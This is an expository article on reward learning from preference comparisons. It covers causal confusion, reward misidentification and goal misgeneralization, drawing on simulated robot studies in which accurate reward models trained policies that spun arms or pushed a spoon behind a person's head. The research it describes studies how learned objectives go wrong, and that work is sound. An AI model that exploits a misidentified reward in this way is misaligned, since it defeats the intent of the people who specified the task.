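# Causal confusion and reward misidentification in reward models learned from preferences

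## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and how it can be wrong

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour. To train it, a person compares two recordings of an agent and marks the better one, and training adjusts the network until the marked recording tends to get the higher score. A second round of training then teaches an agent to maximise that score. People use this method when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In reward misidentification, the network may order new comparisons almost perfectly while the agent that learns from it fails at the task. This often happens because of causal confusion, in which the network scores something that merely accompanied success in the recordings.

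In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state and takes an action. For a robot arm, the state might be a list of joint angles and the position of a spoon, and an action might be turning a joint. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded run. A reward function gives a number to each state and action, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is its return. The learning algorithm changes the policy by trial and error to increase returns.

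Normally an engineer writes the reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied tasks where this is hard, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, because it is unclear how to define success as a function of a robot's sensors. They showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the contractors' preferences, and trained a policy on the model's output. As the policy improved, they collected new clips from it for the contractors to compare. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough for most of the standard tasks they tried in simulated robotics and Atari games.

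*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of causal confusion in such models. It mostly used comparisons collected before any policy training began, and it used no human judges. Each of its simulated tasks has a reward function written into the simulator, the true reward, and a program marks the trajectory with the higher true return as preferred. The reward model is trained on these labels, without access to the true reward. The labels are artificial, but they let the experimenters grade the final policy by the same true reward that produced them, which nobody can do when the labels come from human judgment.

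### From labels to a reward

The formula that links scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the returns of two trajectories, $A$ and $B$. The probability that a judge prefers $B$ is then

$$\Pr(B \text{ beats } A)=\frac{e^{R_B}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}.$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{R_B}$ gives

$$\Pr(B \text{ beats } A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=R_B-R_A,$$

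so the two returns matter only through the gap between them. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 0.5 gives 0.62, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Training runs the formula in reverse, from known labels to an unknown reward. Take a network with adjustable weights $\theta$ and number the labelled pairs from 1 to $n$. For pair $k$, let $\Delta_k$ be the total score that the network gives to the winning trajectory minus the total that it gives to the loser. Training searches for the weights that make the following product, the likelihood, as large as possible:

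$$L(\theta)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta_k}},$$

which is the probability, according to the model, of obtaining exactly these labels. In practice the software minimises the negative logarithm of this product, the cross-entropy loss, which comes to a sum of terms $\log(1+e^{-\Delta_k})$, one for each pair.

The slope of one such term has size $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the winner. A pair with equal scores therefore affects the weights with strength 0.5, while a pair that the model orders correctly by a gap of 5 affects them with strength 0.007. Once the model gets its comparisons right by a wide margin, training does very little to change *how* it gets them right.

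The loss also depends only on the gaps between trajectories' total rewards, not on the reward of any single state. If the trajectories have equal length, adding 10 to the reward of every step leaves every gap the same. Because comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, Christiano and colleagues normalize their model's output to an average of zero. Similarly, if two events always occur together in the recordings, no comparison among those recordings can show which event earned the reward.

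*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of this ambiguity would remain with unlimited data in an idealised case, where judges err exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts and compare every possible full trajectory repeatedly. The comparisons would then determine the reward except in two respects. First, transitions that no run can reach may have any reward. Second, the reward for each step may include an added term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that has the same value $k$ on all starting states. Along a trajectory these terms cancel except for $-k$, so every return shifts by the same amount and the differences between returns stay the same. Neither ambiguity affects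 which policy is best.

That is reassuring, but it depends on the judge making errors. The size of the gap between two trajectories is inferred from how often the judge picks the worse one, so an error rate of 38% implies a gap of about 0.5. If the judge never errs, the comparisons show only which trajectory is better. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons leave more ambiguity about the reward, enough to leave the best policy undetermined in environments with randomness. Most of the simulated labels in the causal confusion literature are error-free.

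The result also requires comparisons that cover everywhere the agent could go, which a finite data set does not provide. Where the data set contains no trajectory, the reward model can take any value without lowering the likelihood. The learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some functions over others, then determines the value.

### A reward that fits every comparison and is wrong

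In an invented example, a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. The reward model has one input, $d$, the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth along a line through the head. It is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive beyond it. The true reward is $-|d|$, which is highest at $d=0$ and falls equally on either side. For simplicity, each trajectory's reward depends only on its endpoint, and the data contain three endpoints, $-1$, $-0.5$ and $0$.

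A learned reward equal to $d$ gives the true values of $-1$, $-0.5$ and $0$ at the three endpoints.

| Endpoints compared | Chance that the second wins, true reward | Chance that the second wins, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| −0.5 and 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| −1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 and +0.5 (not in the data) | 0.38 | 0.62 |

If the judge prefers the endpoint nearer the mouth each time, the likelihood of the three labels is 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.73, or about 0.28, under either reward. More pairs from in front of the face would not distinguish the two rewards, because the functions $d$ and $-|d|$ are equal for every $d$ up to zero. Held-out accuracy (the share of unseen comparisons from the same source that the model orders correctly) would be 100% for both.

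The learned and true rewards differ in the last row. At $d=+0.5$ the learned reward is $+0.5$, higher than at the mouth, but the true reward is $-0.5$. A policy that maximises the learned reward will push the spoon past the mouth as far as the arm can reach, because each further centimetre raises the learned reward.

A single comparison from the far side of zero would start to separate the candidates. If the judge prefers $0$ to $+0.5$, the true reward gave that label a probability of 0.62 and the learned one 0.38, odds of about 1.65 to 1. The learned reward is a straight line, which is simpler than the true reward's line with a kink at zero. That is some reason to expect a network to learn the wrong reward, though this arithmetic can't show what networks actually do. Tien and colleagues observed this substitution in a simulated feeding robot, whose learned reward favoured moving the spoon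 past the mouth and behind the head.

### What a label depends on

A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it influences, can represent the general case. It includes irrelevant inputs, missing inputs and noisy labels, whose effects Tien and colleagues test in their experiments. The causal features $x$ are the inputs on which the true reward depends, and they influence the label through that reward. The nuisance features $z$, or distractors, have no influence on the label but correlate with $x$ in the data. In the feeding task, the gap between spoon and mouth is part of $x$, and the angles of the robot's joints are part of $z$. The unobserved features $u$ influence the label but are missing from the reward model's input. Food that has fallen off the spoon is an example if the input omits it. Noise, $\eta$, can flip a label whatever the features are.

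The likelihood measures how well the model predicts the labels and does not depend on the arrows, so a feature closely correlated with $x$ predicts them about as well as $x$ does. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives an example. An agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal cell, and the water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water is calm when the agent succeeds. A reward model can learn to reward calm water, and a policy can then get that reward by standing still anywhere.

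A reward model is more likely to rely on a spurious feature $z$ when a feature $u$ that affects the labels is unobserved. If $z$ carries information about $u$, a model that uses $z$ will predict held-out labels better than one that ignores it, so the usual test of quality will favour the faulty model.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for wrong labels when two options are close in reward. Its error probability shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so it doesn't account for a judge who sometimes slips at random even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Without such a correction, one careless label on an obvious pair incurs a large penalty in training, and the network may distort its scores to reduce it.

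Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on something correlated with what determines the preference, rather than on what determines it, as in the calm water example. Reward misidentification is the outcome in which the model has low error on held-out comparisons, but a policy trained on it gets poor true reward.

Causal confusion and reward misidentification can each occur without the other. A reward model that relies on a distractor does no damage as long as the distractor stays correlated with the true reward wherever the policy goes. In the worked example, the model misidentifies the reward without relying on a distractor. The true reward depends on the signed distance $d$, and the model uses $d$ but gets the shape of the dependence wrong, so removing every nuisance feature from its input would not fix the error.

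The literature uses the term "causal confusion" loosely. In their introduction, Tien and colleagues give the spoon behind the head as an example of causal confusion, but they later say that the feature at fault is causal. Both statements are defensible if the term covers any reliance on a pattern that holds only in the data. However, this broad sense hides a practical difference, because someone who takes "confusion" to mean reliance on irrelevant inputs will look for inputs to remove, even though the feature at fault here is causal.

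Tien and colleagues use three checks to establish that a reward model has gone wrong in this way. First, the model must do well on unseen comparisons, which rules out ordinary fitting failures. Second, the policy trained on it must do badly under the true reward. Third, the model must score that policy higher than one trained on the true reward. Without the third check, the reward model could be sound and the reinforcement learning could have failed to optimize it.

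### The brake light

The term "causal confusion" comes from work on behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a network learns to copy what an expert does in each state, without a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, while the second's shows only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. It fits the recordings well but drives badly, while the second network drives well. The body of the paper calls a cloned policy's failure to identify the causes of the expert's actions "causal misidentification", so the terminology has been inconsistent from the start.

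The telltale symptom of causal confusion is that extra information makes performance worse. When de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen of the Atari game Pong, the network predicted held-out expert moves better but scored lower in play. They also reprint other researchers' earlier driving results, in which a network with access to the car's past positions had lower prediction error than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99) but averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures vary widely, and the earlier researchers did not offer a causal explanation for them, so the driving results are only suggestive, unlike the controlled Pong test.

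As in reward learning, held-out data cannot reveal the fault because the nuisance correlation still holds there. The correlation breaks only when the network's own actions start to determine which states come next. The trained policy then visits states that differ from those in the data, which is called distribution shift.

The problem is worse for a reward model, however. A cloned driver drifts into unfamiliar states through its own small mistakes, whereas training a policy on a learned reward pushes it towards states that the reward model scores too highly. The error at $d=+0.5$ would be harmless if the model only had to predict labels for spoons in front of the face, but reinforcement learning steers the policy towards that position.

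### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

Goal misgeneralization can look identical to reward misidentification from the outside, because in both cases an agent competently does the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, and generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct throughout, but the policy had learned to run to the right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

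Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure for learning systems in general. A system's goal misgeneralizes when, in a new situation, the system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. The paper distinguishes the *ideal* objective that designers have in mind, the *design* objective they use to build the system, and the *revealed* objective that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives.

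When a policy is trained on a learned reward, that reward serves as the design objective. A policy that carries the spoon past the mouth because the learned reward rises there is doing what it was trained to do, so the mismatch is between the ideal objective and the design objective.

One can tell the cases apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replace the expert with a guide that always takes a wrong order, the agent follows the guide and is penalised repeatedly, although the penalties appear in its observations. The training reward gives this behaviour a low score, whereas a misidentified reward would give it a high one. The third check by Tien and colleagues tests for this kind of misplaced high score.

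The border between misspecification and misgeneralization is blurry, because the reward model is itself a learned function. Shah and colleagues describe misgeneralization as a case where two settings of a network's weights both do well on the training data but differ elsewhere, and inductive bias and chance decide which one training finds. The rewards $d$ and $-|d|$ fit this description, since the labels were correct but there were too few kinds of them. One could fairly call misidentification a misgeneralization inside the reward model, which then gives the policy a bad specification. Chen and colleagues divide the field differently. They use "reward confusion" to mean causal confusion during reward learning, and they treat goal misgeneralization as something causal confusion can produce in an agent.

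The remedy still depends on whether the error is in the reward or the policy. More training in the situations where the policy fails can correct it if the reward is right, because each mistake there lowers its reward. If the reward is misidentified, the same training moves the spoon further behind the head.

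## Robot simulations in which accurate reward models trained failing policies

In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues trained reward models on tens of thousands of correctly labelled comparisons, with inputs containing everything on which the true reward depends. Policies trained on those models still failed. The study was presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023 as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The new title includes both the suspected mechanism, causal confusion, and the outcome, reward misidentification. The main experiment shows that the models learned a wrong reward, but it does not establish whether causal confusion was the reason.

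### Three tasks and their true rewards

In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward at each step is

$$R=-\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}}-p_{\text{target}}\rVert-\lVert a\rVert^{2},$$

where $p$ is a position and $a$ is the pair of torques, or turning forces, that the policy applies at the joints. The arm loses reward for being far from the target and for using force.

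The other two tasks come from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a simulator of care robots. In Feeding, a robot arm with seven joints must bring a spoonful of small spheres, which stand for food, to the mouth of a person whose head starts at a random angle. The true reward is a weighted sum of four parts: minus the distance between spoon and mouth, minus the size of the action, a term for food that reaches the mouth or falls on the floor, and a score for the person's comfort. The comfort score penalizes spilling food on the person and delivering it to the mouth too fast (weight 1 each), moving the spoon fast (0.25), and pressing with more than 10 newtons near the mouth (0.05).

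In Itch Scratching, the robot must scratch a random spot on the person's right arm. The true reward has the same structure, with a scratching term in place of the food term. A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the arm close to the itch, at a point more than a set distance from its previous contact, and with no more than a set force. Holding the tool still on the itch therefore earns nothing from the scratching term.

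The simulator also has a pass mark for each task. In Feeding, the robot must get at least 75% of the food into the person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must make at least 25 scratching motions near the itch (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020, *Assistive VR Gym*). A run lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

The "true" reward is only the measure used to score policies in the simulator, and a policy that succeeds there may still fail with people. Erickson, Gu and Kemp replaced the simulated person with eight volunteers in virtual-reality headsets, and policies trained on the simulator's own reward functions performed poorly. The simulated people in training had fixed heights and did not vary in how they bent at the waist. Policies retrained with varied torso heights and waist angles did significantly better.

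Tien and colleagues describe their tasks as benchmarks "that exhibit causal confusion", so they selected tasks in which the failure occurs. Their results show that the failure can happen under good conditions, but they can't show how often it happens across robot tasks in general.

### What the reward model receives

The reward model takes as input a list of numbers describing the state and the action, rather than a camera image. The simulators' default lists omit some things the true reward depends on, such as what happens to the food. Tien and colleagues added features until the list contained enough information to work out the true reward.

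They also sorted the features by hand into causal ones and distractors. By their count, 5 of the 13 numbers in Reacher are causal: the three coordinates of the gap between fingertip and target, and the two torques. The distractors are the sines and cosines of the arm's angles, its angular velocities and the target's coordinates. In Feeding, 19 of the 40 numbers are causal, and in Itch Scratching, 19 of 42. The distractors in these two tasks include the angles of the robot's joints and the orientation of the spoon or scratching tool.

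This sorting is debatable in places. The comfort score in Feeding uses the spoon's current and previous positions, presumably to measure its speed, yet the list classes the current position as a distractor. This matters for experiments that remove the distractors, because removing the spoon's position may also remove information the true reward depends on. The main experiment is unaffected, since the model receives every feature.

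### From an expert's runs to a learned reward

To produce the comparisons, the experimenters trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded runs in which each action was random with probability $\epsilon$ and the expert's otherwise. They set $\epsilon$ to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The recordings therefore range from expert behaviour to random movement, and the comparisons include both slight and obvious differences in quality.

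The mixing method probably did not cause the failures. Tien and colleagues also tried recordings of a policy at different stages of its training, as earlier researchers had, and found no significant difference in performance.

The largest data set has 324 trajectories. Pairing each with every other gives

$$\frac{324\times 323}{2}=52{,}326$$

comparisons, which a program labels by true return.

The data set is less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. Because the labels contain no errors, they all follow from a single ranking of the 324 trajectories. Merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, could establish that ranking with at most 2,405 comparisons. The other 50,000 or so add no information about which trajectories are better, although they change how much weight each trajectory has in training. At 200 steps per trajectory, the data contain about 65,000 steps of behaviour.

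These results are limited because a program, rather than people, labeled the preferences. Using human judges could have made the results better or worse. People make mistakes, and they may judge short clips, whereas the program adds up reward over a whole run. But Skalse and colleagues showed that a judge's errors carry information about how large the difference in reward is between two options, and error-free labels lack that information.

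The reward model is a small network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and has about 10,000 to 14,000 weights, depending on the task. Training stopped once the loss on a separate set of validation comparisons had not improved for ten passes through the data. To measure held-out accuracy, the experimenters recorded 60 more trajectories and compared all 1,770 pairs.

They then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, soft actor-critic for Reacher and proximal policy optimization for the two care tasks. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward for the same number of steps. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds. In the care tasks, a million steps is about fifteen times as much behaviour as the comparisons contain, so the policy has plenty of opportunity to reach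 states that no recording shows.

### Separating a bad reward from bad training

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a reward by the policy it produces can mislead in two ways. The policy may fail because reinforcement learning did not optimize a sound reward, or succeed because a faulty reward's errors don't matter in the test environment. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A when it can, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

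The test that Tien and colleagues use for misidentification guards against the confusion between a bad reward and bad training. If $J$ is a policy's average true return and $\hat J$ its average learned return, the test requires, besides high held-out accuracy, that

$$J(\pi_{\text{learned}})<J(\pi_{\text{true}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi_{\text{learned}})>\hat J(\pi_{\text{true}}).$$

The second inequality distinguishes a faulty reward model from a learning algorithm that got stuck. If the reward model were sound and the algorithm had got stuck, the model would give the true-reward policy, which does the task well, a higher return than the stuck policy. The experimenters would then know that the algorithm had missed a better solution under the learned reward. This happened with the largest data set in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, where they attributed the poor policy to reinforcement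 learning.

If the learned reward ranks the failing policy above the true-reward policy, better optimization would not have produced the true-reward policy. An algorithm that perfectly maximized the learned reward would find a policy with a learned return at least as high as the failing policy's, and the true-reward policy's learned return is lower than that.

However, the inequality compares only two policies, so it doesn't show that the failing policy is the best one under the learned reward. A third policy might get an even higher learned return and also succeed at the task. The test therefore shows that the reward model makes a serious ranking error, but not what a stronger learning algorithm would learn from the same model.

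### What happened in training

The table gives the results with 52,326 comparisons. Each of the last three columns gives the learned-reward policy's number first, then the true-reward policy's.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 0.100 / 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 0.603 / 0.990 |
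| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 0.013 / 0.970 |

All three tasks meet the conditions for misidentification. The models' accuracy on the training comparisons was 95.4%, 98.7% and 95.4% respectively, about the same as on new comparisons, with the largest drop in Itch Scratching. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded most of the time, so the tasks were learnable in a million steps. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and in most cases with smaller data sets.

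Learned returns are comparable only within a row, because each reward model has its own zero point and scale. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two returns in a row into a predicted preference. The smallest gap is 6.3 (16.6 minus 10.3), in Itch Scratching. For two runs with these average returns, the reward model predicts a 99.8% probability that a judge would prefer the run that fails to scratch. In the other two tasks, the probability is practically 100%. Under the simulator's true reward, the order of the average returns is reversed in all three tasks.

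Using only three seeds is a weakness, particularly because the main results give averages without any measure of spread. In Reacher and Itch Scratching, the differences in success are so large that this hardly matters. Feeding is less clear, because an average success rate of 0.603 could come from three policies that each succeed about 60% of the time, or from two that succeed 90% of the time and one that never does, which would be a different kind of failure.

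The feeding task also has a moderate success rate but a negative average true return. Success depends only on how much food enters the mouth, while the true reward also counts the spoon's distance from the mouth at every step, the forces on the person and the spilled food. A robot could deliver the food and then lose reward by moving past the mouth. This would fit the averages, but it may not have happened in the successful runs.

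In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast instead of reaching for the target. Yet the reward model had correctly given a lower score to a recording of the arm folding without spinning than to one of the arm reaching the target. The model's scores changed when the folded arm also spun.

The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then into and behind the head. Here too, the reward model correctly scored spilling the food below feeding the person, but it gave an even higher score to moving the spoon past the mouth.

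The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch. Tien and colleagues regard this as another type of flailing. The reward model had correctly ranked flailing below scratching in the recordings. This robot and the feeding robot had both learned to approach the right place, but they did the wrong thing there.

### Saliency maps

Tien and colleagues use saliency maps to find which inputs led the learned rewards to encourage the behavior they did, since watching the robots doesn't show this. The maps measure how much the learned reward $\hat r$ changes when one input $x_i$ changes slightly, which is the slope $\partial\hat r/\partial x_i$. They record a run by the policy trained on the learned reward, pass it through the reward network, and compute the slope for every input at every step with the network's weights fixed. A positive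 slope means that a small increase in the input raises the reward.

In the spoon example from the previous section, the learned reward $d$ has a slope of $+1$ everywhere, while the true reward $-|d|$ has a slope of $+1$ in front of the mouth and $-1$ behind it. Saliency maps for the two rewards would look the same on a run that stays in front of the face, but would differ on a run that goes behind the head.

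How much an input contributes to the reward depends on both its slope and how much it varies. An input with a slope of 0.1 and a range of 100 can change the reward by about 10, while one with a slope of 2 and a range of 1 can change it by only 2. The experimenters therefore plot each input's spread over the run next to its slope.

The method comes from Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), who treat saliency maps in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. They trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The saliency map suggested that the network's output depended only on the image after each move, although the true reward also depends on the image before it. They guessed that the network predicted a high reward whenever no goal block was visible, since the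 agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this with handmade images and found that the output was close to 1 when the block was removed altogether, and close to 0 when a second block was added, even when the agent reached a goal.

In the environments tested, policies trained on this network did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even though the network had learned the wrong rule. This held even in a version of the grid with two goals. A saliency map that shows a reward model using the wrong evidence therefore does not establish that a policy trained on that model will fail.

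### EPIC distance

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) measures how far apart two reward functions are without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues designed it to ignore differences that cannot change the best policy, such as the scale of the reward or an added term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which the previous section introduced.

The calculation first puts each reward into a standard form. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a transition out of state $x$, with the action and the next state each drawn independently at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. The standard form is then

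$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

If someone adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, the three terms in $m$ together change by the same amount in the opposite direction, so $C(R)$ stays as it was. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_A),C(R_B)\big)}{2}}.$$

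It is 0 when the standardised rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

The correlation is computed over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and the choice of this distribution can completely change the distance. In the spoon example, the rewards depend only on the state that the agent reaches, so the standard form just subtracts a constant, and the distance depends only on the correlation between $d$ and $-|d|$. Over the endpoints $-1$, $-0.5$ and $0$, the two rewards are equal and their distance is 0. Over $0$, $0.5$ and $1$, they are opposites and their distance is 1. Over all five endpoints, weighted equally, the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71.

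Tien and colleagues therefore compute the distance between learned and true reward twice, once over the data used for reward learning and once over the data the policy produces during reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues had found this distance fairly stable across the coverage distributions they tried, but they recommend broad coverage of realistic transitions, which a recording set that leaves out everything behind the head does not provide.

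The same condition appears in their guarantee. For environments with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the true return lost by optimizing $R_B$ instead of $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the reward. The number $K$ must be large enough that $K$ times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability with which either best policy makes that transition at any given time. If a policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution omits, no value of $K$ is large enough and the guarantee disappears. Even with perfect coverage the bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of the distance is at least 1,600 times the size of the reward. The bound also runs in one direction only, so a large distance does not prove that the policy will be bad.

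In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) also found that EPIC can require the reward of an impossible transition, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, because it draws the next state without regard to the current one. A learned reward has no relevant training data for such a jump and may give it any value. Their alternative, DARD, draws the next state from a model of how the environment behaves, and it predicted policy performance better than EPIC in two simulated settings. This criticism should matter less for the robot study, because its reward models take only a state and an action. However, EPIC still combines states with actions that the agent may never have taken in those states.

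### Measuring how far the policy moves from the data

Tien and colleagues measure distribution shift with an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a state–action pair $x$ in the reward model's training data, and $q(x)$ its probability under the policy trained on the learned reward. The divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over pairs that the policy produces. Neither probability is known, so they use a classifier to estimate the ratio.

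The experimenters take 50 trajectories from each source, split them into state–action pairs, and train a network to tell which source a pair came from. The network outputs a number $c(x)$, and $1/(1+e^{-c(x)})$ is its estimated probability that $x$ came from the policy. With equal amounts of data from each source, the best output at any $x$ minimises

$$q(x)\log\left(1+e^{-c}\right)+p(x)\log\left(1+e^{c}\right).$$

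Setting the slope with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p(x)e^{c}-q(x)}{1+e^{c}}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c(x)=\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The classifier's output therefore estimates the quantity to be averaged, as Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) derive in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. Its mean over the policy's pairs estimates the divergence of $q$ from $p$, and the negative of its mean over the training pairs estimates the divergence of $p$ from $q$. The two divergences generally differ, so Tien and colleagues report their sum, the symmetric KL divergence.

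For Feeding with the full set of features, the sum was 4.7. If the two averages were equal, a typical state–action pair would be about eleven times as probable in its own source as in the other. Larger values need more caution because the exact divergence is infinite when the policy produces states that never occur in the training data, and the estimate then depends on how confident the classifier becomes before its training stops. A very high value indicates that the two sources are easy to tell apart, but its exact size means little.

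## The view that the model relies on features that do not matter

Eight of the thirteen numbers that the Reacher model receives play no part in the formula for the true reward. Perhaps the model failed because some of these irrelevant inputs happened to correlate with success in the recordings, so the model put weight on them and the policy then optimized for them. If this view is right, deleting the irrelevant inputs and training again on the same kind of comparisons should improve the policy.

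Tien and colleagues ran this test, and the prediction held in Reacher. In the same paper, they trace other failures to gaps in the data and to missing information, so they don't offer distractors as a complete explanation.

### Removing the distractors from Reacher

Tien and colleagues classified the inputs. The last two columns follow from the reward formula and the geometry of the arm.

| Input | Numbers | Class | Relation to the true reward | Can the policy change it? |
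|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between fingertip and target | 3 | Causal | Its length is subtracted | Yes |
| Torques at the two joints | 2 | Causal | Their squares are subtracted | Yes |
| Cosines of the joint angles | 2 | Distractor | Help to determine the gap | Yes |
| Sines of the joint angles | 2 | Distractor | Help to determine the gap | Yes |
| Coordinates of the target | 2 | Distractor | Help to determine the gap | No |
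| Angular velocities of the joints | 2 | Distractor | None at the current step | Yes |

The distractors are of two quite different kinds. If the two segments of the arm have lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, and the second angle $\theta_2$ is relative to the first, then one coordinate of the fingertip is

$$l_1\cos\theta_1+l_2(\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2-\sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2),$$

and the other has a similar form. Subtracting the target's coordinates gives the gap. The angles and the target therefore offer a second, roundabout route to information that the model already has, and a model that used them correctly would do no harm. Angular velocity is irrelevant in a stronger sense. Once the gap and the torques are known, it adds nothing about the reward at that step.

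Tien and colleagues removed the distractors in stages and measured the resulting policies' performance under the true reward. They used the medium data set, which has 120 trajectories and 7,140 comparisons between them. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in, and removing all eight improved it greatly. They also found, at two data set sizes, that policies trained with distractors moved much further from the comparison data than policies trained without them.

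This is better evidence than a saliency map alone, because the experimenters changed the suspected cause and saw the outcome change. The public code from Tien, He and colleagues includes the "pure" version of Reacher, which removes the distractors, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

The gradual, nearly straight decline suggests that several distractors contribute. If one input were responsible for the whole effect, performance should change sharply when that input is removed and stay flat otherwise. However, the shape of the line could depend on the order in which the distractors were removed.

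An earlier version of the study found a similar pattern in recordings of human demonstrators. True reward rose as the experimenters removed raw features from the reward model's input and added "privileged" ones. The problem can therefore arise with human demonstrations as well as with recordings of expert policies that have random actions mixed in.

The extra input in the Pong experiment by de Haan and colleagues improved held-out prediction, but the distractors in Reacher slightly lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons. The comparisons must therefore have contained some evidence against the distractors, and the original model failed to use it.

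The ablation also depends on knowledge that is seldom available. Tien and colleagues could sort the inputs only because they had the formula for the true reward in front of them. (Later methods look for a substitute for that knowledge in sparse networks or in people's stated reasons.)

### The saliency map of the spinning arm

In the saliency map for a run of the spinning Reacher arm, Tien and colleagues found three apparent faults.

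The learned reward rises slightly with each of the two angular velocities, so turning faster in the positive direction raises the score. This reflects a slight correlation in the training data, where states with high velocity tended to have somewhat higher reward. Both velocities also vary over a very large range during the spinning run, which is why Tien and colleagues regard them as the main reason for the policy's high learned return.

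The second fault is in one component of the gap, the difference between fingertip and target along the $y$ axis. The learned reward increases as this difference grows, but Tien and colleagues expected the reward to decrease.

Third, the model penalises the torque at the first joint, which drives the spin, but rewards the torque at the second joint at nearly every step. The true reward penalises both. In the model trained without distractors, the slopes for torque are largely negative, as Tien and colleagues expect.

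That last result considerably strengthens the case, because removing the distractors also fixed the weight on torque, which is a causal feature. A distractor can distort the weight on a causal feature if the two are correlated. For example, torque makes the joints turn faster, so a model that puts some weight on speed has to adjust the weight on torque to fit the same comparisons.

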